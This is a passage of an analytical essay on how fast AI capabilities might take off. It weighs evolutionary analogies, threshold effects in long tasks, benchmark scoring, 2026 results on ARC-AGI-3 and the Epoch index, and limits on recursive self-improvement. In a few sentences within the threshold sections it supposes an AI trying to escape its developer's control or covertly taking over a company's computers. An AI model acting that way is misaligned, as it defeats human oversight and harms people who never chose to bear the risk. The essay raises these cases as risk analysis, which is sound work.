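Developers, by contrast, try to make AI useful at every stage. If Christiano is right, they would have found the change that separates humans from chimpanzees much earlier, in a system that was still weak in other ways. AI Impacts similarly argues that if something had selected animals for human-like success from the start, it could probably have produced creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like humans but somewhat less capable. This reply removes the main reason to think that AI must repeat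 the human jump, but AI progress still might not be smooth, because developers could miss an important change for other reasons.

### What the small change unlocked

Yudkowsky answered in 2021 that although evolution wasn't selecting for scientific ability, it still produced a change to a fairly ordinary brain that made physics, chemistry and metallurgy possible together. He argued that the change must have been small because so few genes separate humans from chimpanzees.

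This is strong evidence that such designs exist, but much weaker evidence about what developers will find on the way to one. Yudkowsky says there were no creatures that generalised 95% as well as humans but had a tenth of the impact, and he attributes this to how the underlying mechanism of thinking worked, not to what evolution was selecting for. Christiano could reply that evolution's path can't show this, because evolution never selected for partial scientific ability. We don't know what would have happened if it had.

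Yudkowsky also accepts that machine learning may take a different route, since learning many shallow patterns might produce useful systems with no animal equivalent. He finds it "very plausibly true" that the first truly general AI will be weaker than the first humans, because developers will be looking for generality.

Yudkowsky disagrees with Christiano about what would happen next. Evolution couldn't suddenly give an early human a brain a hundred times larger, but a company with a promising general system could quickly give it a hundred times as much computing power. He sees no reason why the system should then need at least five years to do anything dramatic. So they could agree about why human abilities jumped and still disagree about AI takeoff. A crude general AI might be useful for years, as Christiano expects, or only for the few months it takes to build a larger one. The history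 of chimpanzees can't settle this, because no one could scale up their brains.

### Whether developers could miss what evolution missed

Ngo split Christiano's reply into two questions. The first is whether simple changes that evolution never made would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. The second is whether AI developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement. He put the chance of a yes at 50% for the first and 30% for the second. If the reply needs a yes to both, and the two are independent, it has a 15% chance of working.

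Ngo nevertheless moved only slightly towards a very fast takeoff. He told a commenter that he wasn't confident these were the right questions, and that they left out most other considerations. Another commenter objected that a yes to the first question could equally support a sudden takeoff, because it would mean simple changes can make minds far more capable. The objection is fair, since the same fact supports Christiano's view by explaining why evolution was slow and Yudkowsky's by showing how much improvement there was to find. Which view it supports more depends on the second question.

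Ngo points out that researchers have overlooked important ideas before. Most of the field dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early form of them in their book *Perceptrons*. Ngo also suspects that nobody would have predicted huge gains from cultural learning in chimpanzees before seeing an example of it.

He thinks AI may resemble evolution more than other technologies do, because people design only its broad outlines and an automatic training process does the rest. Developers may be unable to specify exactly which abilities they want, and may instead train a system on whatever tasks are easiest to measure and hope that wider abilities follow. GPT-3, for example, was trained to predict text, and its other skills were largely by-products.

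This is the best reason to doubt that trying to make AI useful will make its progress smooth. But developers test their models, keep the useful ones and train them further on the work that customers want, and evolution did nothing like this for technology. Developers should therefore notice a useful by-product while it is still weak, unless it appears only when a system is already very powerful.

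Ngo also doubts that the general history of technology is the right comparison. AI depends on computing power, which has become exponentially cheaper. If computing power can substitute for new ideas, its steady growth should smooth out the effect of discoveries. But if it makes ideas more valuable, an idea found late would cause a bigger jump than the same idea found early. He suggests studying fields that depend directly on another resource whose price is falling rapidly, such as DNA sequencing.

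### What if culture did most of the work?

Humans may owe much of their success to language and teaching. Nobody could build a nuclear power station without what earlier generations had learned. AI Impacts considers it unclear whether humans succeed mainly because they are more intelligent individually or as a group. It would take the argument from human origins more seriously if individual humans turned out to be radically better than apes at mental tasks that evolution had plausibly been selecting for.

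Culture might still explain a sudden change. Ngo discusses research suggesting that culture becomes much more useful when animals copy one another more accurately. If each learner in a chain copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the first error comes at about the tenth step on average. At 95% accuracy it comes at about the twentieth step, and at 99% at about the hundredth. Yudkowsky's account of reinvestment uses the same arithmetic.

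A small improvement in memory or social skills could therefore have made culture suddenly worthwhile. Ngo gave a 40% chance that something like this was the main reason other species lack advanced cultural skills. He gave a 45% chance that culture would have been useful to other species but didn't evolve, because language needs both a speaker and a listener, and natural selection mostly favors traits that benefit individuals. He gave the remaining 15% to cultural skills being too complex to evolve until an animal has developed other abilities.

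A commenter pointed out that some skills, such as catching a fish, are much easier to copy than others, such as building a house. Each skill might catch on abruptly, while the number of skills a group could pass on rose smoothly. Ngo thought this was a good point.

If culture was the main cause, the human jump is weaker evidence that AI still lacks some simple method of thinking. Language models learn from a huge amount of human writing, so they have had much of the benefit of culture from the start. A similar threshold might still exist for AIs that learn from one another's work. Developers could look for it by measuring how reliably one system builds on another's discoveries.

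Studying people today makes it difficult to tell which cause of the human takeoff mattered most. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* argues that genes went on evolving for some ten thousand generations in a world that culture had already changed. Human children are unusually good at absorbing knowledge, for instance, but this may be a result of culture rather than its cause. For the same reason, we can't assume that a feature of the modern brain set off the takeoff.

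Quintin Pope rejects the comparison more completely in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*. He criticises the argument that, just as evolution slowly produced human learning, which soon outpaced it, training would produce an AI that gains abilities faster than training can add them. Pope argues that the human jump happened for reasons specific to evolution. One is that animals can't pass on what they learn through their genes, so nearly all of it was lost at death until culture preserved it. Developers need only minutes to copy everything a trained model has learned, so AI doesn't need a similar breakthrough to start accumulating knowledge. The comparison would become more relevant if an AI could keep learning by itself, much faster than its developers could train it.

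## Whether the jump is in the progress or in the measure

If Christiano is right about human origins, people's technological ability rose sharply while the abilities that evolution was selecting for improved gradually. AI could follow the same pattern. Its test scores or its effects on the world might jump without any special trigger, even though the abilities behind them had improved steadily.

### A hundred steps in a row

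Suppose an AI has to complete a task with 100 steps, and a mistake at any step ruins the result. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, its chance of succeeding is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. At 99% per step the chance is about 37%, and at 99.9% it is about 90%.

Nothing sudden has to happen to the AI between these points. The table below assumes that its rate of mistakes halves every year.

| Year | Chance of a mistake at each step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Length of task it finishes half the time |
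|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 1 | 5% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 2 | 2.5% | 8% | 27 steps |
| 3 | 1.25% | 28% | 55 steps |
| 4 | 0.63% | 53% | 111 steps |
| 5 | 0.31% | 73% | 221 steps |

The chance of finishing rises by less than one percentage point in the first year and by 25 points in the fourth. Someone who tested the AI only on the whole task would see almost no improvement for a year or two and then a rapid climb.

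Real tasks are more forgiving, because an AI can notice a mistake and go back. If it gets 10% of steps wrong but fixes nine in ten of those, it does as well as an AI that gets 1% wrong. Learning to check its own work could therefore raise its chance of finishing from 0.003% to 37%. If it learned this all at once, a fairly modest new skill would have a very large effect.

Shorter tasks make the overall effect more gradual. The AI in the table finishes a ten-step task 35% of the time at the start and 60% a year later, so people would probably use it for short jobs, and check the results, well before they trusted it with long ones. Since the economy contains tasks of every length, the benefits would arrive over several years.

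The example implies a sudden effect only where something important depends on one long task. An unsupervised research project might be such a task. So might an AI's attempt to escape its developer's control, since the attempt could end if anyone noticed a single step.

### When a little more is worth a lot more

AI Impacts discusses a more general version of this idea, which it calls "payoff thresholds". Even if boats improve only a little every year, in some particular year one will first be able to reach the next island. Economic value, or the ability to take over the world, might likewise jump while the technology improves smoothly.

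AI Impacts replies that people will spend more to reach a valuable threshold, and that this spending offsets much of the gain. In its example, existing guns fire at 100 metres a second, and a gun that fires at just over 500 would be a hundred times more useful than one that fires at just under 500. Manufacturers would be willing to develop the faster gun even if it cost nearly a hundred times as much to produce. Buyers would get a much better gun for a much higher price, so value for money would hardly change. But the speed of guns might jump, because manufacturers would have such a strong reason to reach 500.

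If this argument is right, jumps should be more common in technical measures than in value. AI Impacts calls the argument theoretical and doesn't know how well the evidence supports it. The main example is nuclear weapons, which seem to fit the pattern.

The reply works best when people can see the threshold in advance and can reach it by spending more. AI developers may not know which improvement will make a system reliable enough to work alone, and so may be unable to spend extra on it beforehand. The reply also concerns value for money, which differs from the effect on the world. An army that paid a hundred times as much for its new guns would still win battles it used to lose. If an AI escaped its developer's control, the harm would fall mostly on people who had never paid for the AI or had any chance to weigh its cost.

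### How a scale can create or hide a jump

In the table above, the same progress looks different in each column. The rate of mistakes halves every year, the task length doubles, and the chance of finishing rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off. Ord argues that most measures of AI have this problem, because even people who agreed on which of two systems was more intelligent might disagree on how to put numbers on the difference.

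Ord's example is chess. Researchers usually rate chess programs on the Elo scale, and these ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength. If one player is three times as strong as another on that measure, the stronger player's odds of winning are three to one. The programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have therefore grown exponentially. Ord thinks it is unclear which description is better.

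AI Impacts partly avoids this problem by measuring a jump in years of earlier progress. If one forecaster extends a straight line through Elo ratings and another extends an exponential curve through playing strength, they will make the same prediction and agree on how many years early a new program is. But if the second forecaster fits a straight line to playing strength instead, the two will disagree, because ordinary progress will soon look like a leap to the second.

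On some scales, perfect performance is infinite. Engineers often measure a machine by its mean time between failures. If an AI makes fewer mistakes over time and eventually makes none, its mean time between failures becomes infinite, while its reliability only rises to 100%. Ord compares this to an early mathematical description of black holes, which contained an infinity at the edge of the hole. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity came from their choice of coordinates and that nothing infinite happens there.

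Some properties of growth don't depend on the scale used to measure it. For example, if a quantity reaches infinity at some date, so does its logarithm. But a quantity can grow faster than exponentially while its logarithm doesn't, so a claim that AI progress is "faster than exponential" means little without a stated measure.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers have argued about this problem since 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger models had it. On several arithmetic problems, for instance, models did little better than chance until they reached a certain size, then improved sharply. Nobody could have predicted the improvement by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

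Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that much of the sharpness came from the scoring. An addition test might give no credit unless every digit is right. If a model's chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 90%, its chance of getting a whole five-digit answer right rises from 3% to 59%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit instead, performance improved much more smoothly. They also made image-recognition systems appear to gain abilities suddenly, just by choosing a strict enough measure.

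This is the 100-step example with fewer steps, and it explains many of the reported jumps. The effects are still real, though. An accountant can't use a sum with only four of its five digits correct, so an all-or-nothing score is the right one for that work.

Later research suggests that some of the jumps aren't caused by how tasks are scored. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, models performed near chance until their text prediction reached a certain quality, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

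In 2025, Rosie Zhao and colleagues offered an explanation that partly reconciles the two sides. They trained small models repeatedly from different random starting points and found that the results could split into models that learned a skill well and models that hardly learned it. Larger models were more likely to learn the skill well, and this likelihood rose gradually with size. A company that trains only one very large model at a time would see just one of these outcomes, so it could get a sudden new ability even though the odds of getting it had been improving smoothly for years.

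A sharp rise in a test score is weak evidence of a sharp change in the model until someone has tried a measure that registers partial progress. If the rise is still sharp on that measure, it usually involves one skill, and a takeoff would require many important skills to improve suddenly at the same time.

### The leap on ARC-AGI-3

The sharpest recent rise is on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. ARC Prize released it in March 2026, when the best model scored 0.50%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities".

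The Epoch Capabilities Index rose much more steadily over the same months. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into this index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The record was 158.6 in March and 162.5 in June, and Astra raised it to 167 in September. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to earlier models, gave 165.3 for the beginning of September, with a 90% range of 162 to 171. Astra was less than two points above the line, or about six weeks ahead of it.

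Steady improvement can produce both results. In the kind of statistical model Epoch AI uses to combine mathematics tests, each one-point gain in ability multiplies a system's odds of answering a given question by a fixed factor. Suppose the odds triple every month, starting from a 0.5% chance of success. The chance rises to only 1.5% after one month and 4% after two, but it goes from 29% after four months to 55% after five.

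The scores on ARC-AGI-3 roughly fit this pattern. If we treat them as chances of success, the odds about tripled each month, both from March to July and from July to September. This calculation is crude because it relies on three scores from two companies, the first very close to zero, and because ARC-AGI-3 scores also depend on how many actions a system needs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that came out two weeks before Opus 5, scored only 7.8%. So the calculation can't show that progress was steady, but it does show that the rise from 0.5% to 62.7% didn't require a sudden jump in ability.

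A steady index also has limits as evidence. Because it combines many tests, a jump in one ability could almost disappear in the average. If that ability were the one that mattered most for AI research, the index would be slow to reflect the jump.

### Same model, different score

Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day. The difference came from the harness, the software that presents each game to the model and manages its memory. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. A second harness uses features that OpenAI designed to also preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compress long conversations.

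The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness at maximum effort. With both models in the standard harness, the gain from Sol to Astra was about 55 points. Many reports instead compared Astra's 99.9% in the second harness with Sol's 7.8% in the standard one, a difference of 92 points.

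OpenAI had noticed the effect before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. With the two settings on, Sol solved all six levels.

The extra points are more than a measurement error, because someone who uses the model with those settings has a more capable system than someone who doesn't. The settings released ability that the model already had, much as a new method might use spare computing power. Developers can find gains like this very quickly because they don't have to train anything. But these gains tend to run out quickly, and in this case the score is already close to its maximum.

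ARC Prize found a more abrupt change within individual games. Before releasing the test, it had about 500 members of the public play the games and recorded how many actions people typically needed to finish each level. Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected that AI would learn to solve the games but need many more actions than people. It describes a "binary-like pattern", in which leading models perform about as efficiently as people once they have figured out how a game works.

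This is some evidence for the sudden view, because the stage in which AI solves a game clumsily seems to be short or missing. However, a system works out different games at different times, so many small, sudden successes can add up to a gradual rise across the whole test. The intermediate scores suggest that this is roughly what happened.

### The change of pace in 2024

The best candidate for a real break in the recent record came two years earlier, around April 2024. According to Epoch AI, its index rose by about 8 points a year before then and about 15 a year afterwards, though the earliest data are very uncertain. The change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with developers' growing use of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful results. Epoch AI also estimates that growth in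 METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete sped up by about 40% in late 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability, then checking how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the four measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. They reasoned at length, used more computing power to answer each question, and had more reinforcement learning. Because these changes all came within a few months, Epoch AI can't say which mattered most.

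The initial step was small by the standards of takeoff forecasts. In Epoch AI's later data, the line for reasoning models begins in September 2024 about 4.7 points above the line for other models, or around nine months of progress at the older rate. The faster pace that followed mattered more, and two years later the reasoning line was about 20 points above where the older line would have been, a lead of about three years. This is consistent with Grace's claim that jumps in technology often come with a change of speed.

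The acceleration may also have been gradual, since on any single measure several smoothly accelerating curves fit nearly as well as the pair of straight lines. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that developers may not have trained their models for such conditions, but it also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that accelerated mostly concern mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

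This episode gives some support to the view that triggers can be specific, since progress sped up after developers introduced an identifiable change in method. But the first reasoning models were only a few points better than their predecessors, and companies had sold several generations of them by 2026. That fits Christiano's expectation that a new method will appear in a weak form first.

### Readings from November 2026

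Newer results are further from the old trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index, above the pre-Astra trend. That trend gives 168 for mid-November, with a 90% range of about 164 to 174, so the new model is about five months early and at the top of the range. One result like this could be chance. Epoch AI has also changed how it calculates the index (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*), so scores from different editions may not be strictly comparable.

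Five months is also far short of the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts looks for in other technologies. At 14 points a year, a ten-year jump would be 140 points, nearly three times the rise from GPT-4 to Fable 5.2. The ten-year standard may be too high for such a fast-moving field, where a jump of two or three years would be alarming.

The estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and depends heavily on similar choices about measurement. METR used Anthropic's own version of the index. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warns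 that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

Even the shape of the progress curve depends on which models one counts. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single step up in progress, with Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out, because the data that include them look like a continuing acceleration. Outsiders may therefore see a jump while people inside the company see progress that keeps accelerating.

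### Why METR's time horizons can't settle it

METR's time horizon can't currently show whether recent progress has jumped, accelerated or stayed on trend, though it ought to be a good measure for this. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that an AI can complete half the time. METR's tasks go up to only 16 hours of human work, and METR says its present set can't give reliable estimates beyond that. Its spring 2026 estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. A model that could do a week's work and one that could do a year's might both be recorded as "more than 16 hours".

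Longer tasks would solve only part of the problem. Ord points out that a time horizon resembles a mean time between failures. In the table at the beginning, it doubles each time the rate of mistakes halves, and it would become infinite if the AI stopped making mistakes. Even then, the AI would be perfectly reliable only at the kinds of computer work that METR tests, and it might still learn slowly or lack originality.

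Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Naam complains that such tests overstate what AI can do in messy real work. This is a separate problem, because even a reliable score might not describe the ability that matters.

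### Which claims need a break in ability

Steady progress can change the world suddenly if AI crosses a threshold. AI could improve at a constant rate and still become useful for long projects, or able to escape its developers' control, within a year or two. That is enough to support Yudkowsky's claim that an AI with 95% of the technology might have much less than 10% of the effect. But crossing a threshold doesn't by itself make an AI far more intelligent than any person, because an AI that makes fewer mistakes at work people can already do becomes dependable without necessarily gaining new kinds of ability. A leap to superintelligence within days would still require a method like the one Byrnes describes, or a feedback loop with very short rounds.

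A threshold alone also doesn't show that nobody will see a jump coming. In the second year of the table, the AI still fails at the 100-step task more than nine times out of ten, but its developer could measure how often it makes a mistake at each step and predict that it would succeed about half the time two years later. The developer would have no such warning if the rate of mistakes suddenly dropped. Even with steady progress, the prediction requires knowing roughly how many steps the task has. Developers can estimate this for a programming project, but nobody has a good estimate for taking over a company's computers without being caught.

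A threshold by itself also gives the first company to cross it only a temporary lead. If a rival is a year behind and both improve at the same rate, the rival will cross it a year later. The leader would have to use that year to stop its competitors or speed up its own progress.

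## Whether AI doing AI research is strong enough to be the trigger

A company with a year's lead could keep that lead if its AI sped up its research enough. AI already does some AI research, and companies have started to measure how much, so this trigger is less mysterious than a missing insight. Sceptics doubt that the feedback is strong enough to cause a sudden jump. If each improvement leads to a smaller one, the feedback fades, and progress continues to depend on adding chips, money and people.

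### Ideas that get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad set out the sceptical case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). An intelligence explosion requires AI to keep improving at an accelerating rate for a long time, and he thinks research doesn't normally work that way. Good ideas get harder to find. Chipmakers, for example, came to need about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the density of their chips. The slowest-improving part of a complicated system also tends to hold up progress in the whole, and growth eventually meets physical limits. Large increases in computing power often bring only modest gains in performance, as in chess. Thorstad concludes that such an unusual prediction needs strong evidence, and that its supporters haven't provided it.

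The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas see a similar pattern in AI, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. AI progress has sped up, but each unit of progress has taken more resources than the last. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

That alone doesn't rule out an explosion, since the growth models behind the forecast already account for it. Needing 18 times as many researchers is a serious problem for an industry that has to hire and train them, but a much smaller one for a company that can run a million copies of an AI researcher. Thorstad's point about the slowest part is harder to answer, because copying a researcher doesn't produce more chips or time.

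Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) found in a review, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, that attempts to make language models improve themselves directly have mostly levelled off quickly. One method, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, stops helping after a few rounds. More ambitious systems rewrite the software around the model but still rely on tests that people designed. El Louadi (2025) argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement in the sixty years since Good's essay.

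These results are weaker evidence about a whole company. In many of the experiments the underlying model stays the same, while a company can use AI to help build a new model with more data and computing power. El Louadi also wrote before companies published most of their figures on automated research.

### Experiments that need computers

Forethought notes that sceptics of an intelligence explosion often focus on hardware. AI researchers have to test their ideas, which takes a lot of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on the final training of its models. The rest went on experiments and training runs that didn't directly produce a released model.

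How much this matters depends on how easily researchers can replace experiments with thought. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution. A standard formula for combining thinking (L) and experimental computing (E) into research effort (R), with equal weight on each, is:

R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity is 1/(1−ρ). Suppose L and E both start at 1, and AI then supplies 1,000 times as much thinking while the number of chips stays the same.

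| How easily thinking replaces experiments | Elasticity | Research effort afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | No change |
| With difficulty | 0.5 | 2 times |
| Moderately well | 1 | 32 times |
| Easily | 2 | 266 times |

With the same chips, even unlimited thinking would at most double research effort if the elasticity is 0.5, but an elasticity of 2 would allow an enormous acceleration.

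Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Cunningham and colleagues report an inconclusive attempt to estimate the elasticity from how laboratories responded to changes in the relative price of labour and computing. The estimate is difficult partly because bigger models may need bigger experiments. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, every gain in efficiency lets them run more experiments on the same chips, but if they have to test ideas at nearly full scale, each experiment needs more computing as models grow.

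The bottleneck can change the forecast even if thinking replaces experiments moderately well. According to an automated summary of Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, giving computing two-thirds of the weight cuts the returns to research about threefold, to below 1. With that weight, 1,000 times as much thinking in the example above would raise research effort only tenfold.

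One reply from forecasters who expect an explosion is that AI could waste much of its labour and still transform the pace of research. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines more than 100,000 times as many researchers as a leading laboratory has, and suggests that they could fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year. That requires research effort to rise only about tenfold. If the elasticity is 1, 100,000 times as many researchers would be enough even if thinking had only a fifth of the weight in the formula, because 100,000 raised to the power of 0.2 is 10. But if the elasticity is 0.5 and the weights are equal, no number of researchers is enough.

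The quality of the new researchers might also matter more than their number. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Davidson estimates that the number of top researchers behind today's biggest innovations is perhaps only in the "double digits". If good judgement about which experiments to run is that scarce, copies of the best researchers could get far more out of the same chips. This would help most where laboratories now waste experiments on poor ideas and programming mistakes.

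AI could also help produce more chips. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives the example of a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run but does a skilled worker's job. It might earn $20 or even $200 an hour, and the profits would pay for many more chips. This is good reason to doubt that a shortage of chips would stop progress for long. It is weaker support for a sudden takeoff, because someone still has to build the factories, and Cunningham and colleagues expect these economic loops to be slower.

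The final training of a model can be a bottleneck as well. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better algorithms help only if a developer has enough computing power to use them. They write ability as:

C = min(A, T) × T

In the formula, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles ability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing. In this case, an automated laboratory could invent much better algorithms and have to wait years for the computers that make them useful. The formula isn't meant to describe exactly how AI works, and it exaggerates the dependence on scale that Gundlach and colleagues found.

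### The part left for people

A second kind of shortage comes from work that people still have to do. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models a project as a long series of decisions, some of which an AI can't make because it can't tell what its user wants. A person has to make those decisions, check the results, and correct mistakes.

The model has the same form as Amdahl's law, a rule about how much faster a computer program can run when many processors share the work. If AI does a share p of the work N times as fast, the whole job speeds up by:

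1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

If people have to do a tenth of the work, the job can't go more than 10 times as fast, however quick the AI is. If they have to do 1%, the limit is 100 times. In Liang's model, a better AI reduces the human effort per decision, but a project twice as large still needs twice as much human effort.

Anthropic has run into this problem. Claude writes code so fast that human review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. But the bottleneck can move, because a company that is waiting for reviewers has a strong reason to automate reviewing, and its speed then depends on the next slowest step.

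Liang's model predicts that human effort stays proportional to the size of the project until AI can do everything without help, and then drops sharply. Taken literally, this means a moderate speed-up for years, followed by a jump when the last human decisions disappear. But the model gives no reason to expect the final human share to vanish all at once. If it fell gradually from 10% to 1% and then to 0.1%, the maximum speed-up would rise from 10 times to 100 and then 1,000 times, so progress would accelerate steeply instead of jumping.

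Liang also explains how the model could be wrong. If an AI could learn during a project what its user wants, it might need to ask less and less often. Tests that a computer can run would also reduce the need for human checking. AI research has many such tests, since a program can easily measure whether a new training method makes an AI better at predicting text. But it is much harder to test whether a research direction will be worth two years' work. Liang's simulations don't help settle whether the model is right, because they assume its rules.

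Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, thinks AI research is more like mathematics, where AI has improved extraordinarily fast. Noahpinion quotes him comparing 2023, when models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, with late 2026, when one solved a famous open problem in 88 hours. Patel expects the same mixture of persistence and skill to uncover many overlooked improvements to AI. The comparison fits the thinking and coding parts of research, but AI researchers often have to train a new model to check an idea, which mathematicians don't have to do to check a proof.

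Even a perfect researcher has to wait for results. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates researchers who differ only in how well they choose what to test next. Suppose one in ten of the available ideas works. A researcher who identifies the best idea 90% of the time, and otherwise picks at random, succeeds in 91% of tests. One who identifies it 10% of the time succeeds in 19%. Each test takes both of them equally long, so the better researcher is only about five times as fast.

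In the simulations, a perfect researcher needed about 95 times as long in a field where tests were 100 times slower. This is a strong argument against sudden breakthroughs in fields such as drug development. It is weaker for AI because, as Luuk accepts, digital fields allow much faster trial and error. The model also assumes that intelligence can't shorten a test or suggest a better kind of test, which good researchers often do.

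### What companies have measured

In September 2026, Anthropic published a direct measure of how much of its research AI does. The measure uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where AI "leads", it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

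Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models did the rating. It acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. If the models rated too generously, the 26% is too high, but that would explain the increase only if they rated recent work more generously. Some of the steepness may come from the scale, because a task counts towards the 26% only once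 Claude moves from doing large parts of it to leading it.

The index also gives little information about speed. If the 26% of the work that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. If Claude also halved the time for another 64% of the work, research would be about 2.4 times as fast. Both cases fit the published figures, and the gain could be smaller than in either if experiments are the real constraint.

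In the same month, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reported no sustained twofold acceleration that Anthropic could attribute to AI.

METR's later estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled is compatible with this if AI caused 80% of the increase, as METR guessed. AI by itself would then have made progress about 1.8 times as fast, which is still below twofold. According to Noahpinion, METR was confident that the acceleration in late 2025 didn't come from faster growth in training compute. That leaves other possible causes, such as more staff and more experiments.

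Woodhouse writes in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that Anthropic has since acknowledged its pace could be twice that of 2024–25. If so, Woodhouse argues, the company has largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement. It may have met that definition, but an intelligence explosion would require the pace to keep rising.

OpenAI's researchers have also greatly increased their use of AI. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the steep rise in late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The chart is good evidence that researchers find AI useful, but it measures spending rather than research progress. If a company spends far more on AI for the same progress, it is getting lower returns.

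Evidence about the results is more mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a roughly eightfold increase in the lines of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in one of Anthropic's comparisons, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. AI systems now generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on a well-defined optimisation problem, but they often fail at complex debugging.

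There is less evidence about whole research projects. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, in which AI's ideas for AI research got high ratings compared with people's. They also cite Trehan and Chopra's *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), which finds weaknesses in research taste and execution across four attempts at autonomous research. Four attempts are too few to show what AI can't do, but they suggest that an AI with promising ideas may still fail to turn them into results.

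### How strong the loop is

Cunningham and colleagues combine evidence of this kind into a rough test of whether the loop could sustain itself. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if a company stopped adding people and computing power. In their model it would if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- The return to research, r. They put it at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year.
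- The extra research effort that comes from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is the number they know least about.
- The number of index points that come from better algorithms. They use 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency, or about 4.5 points for each doubling.

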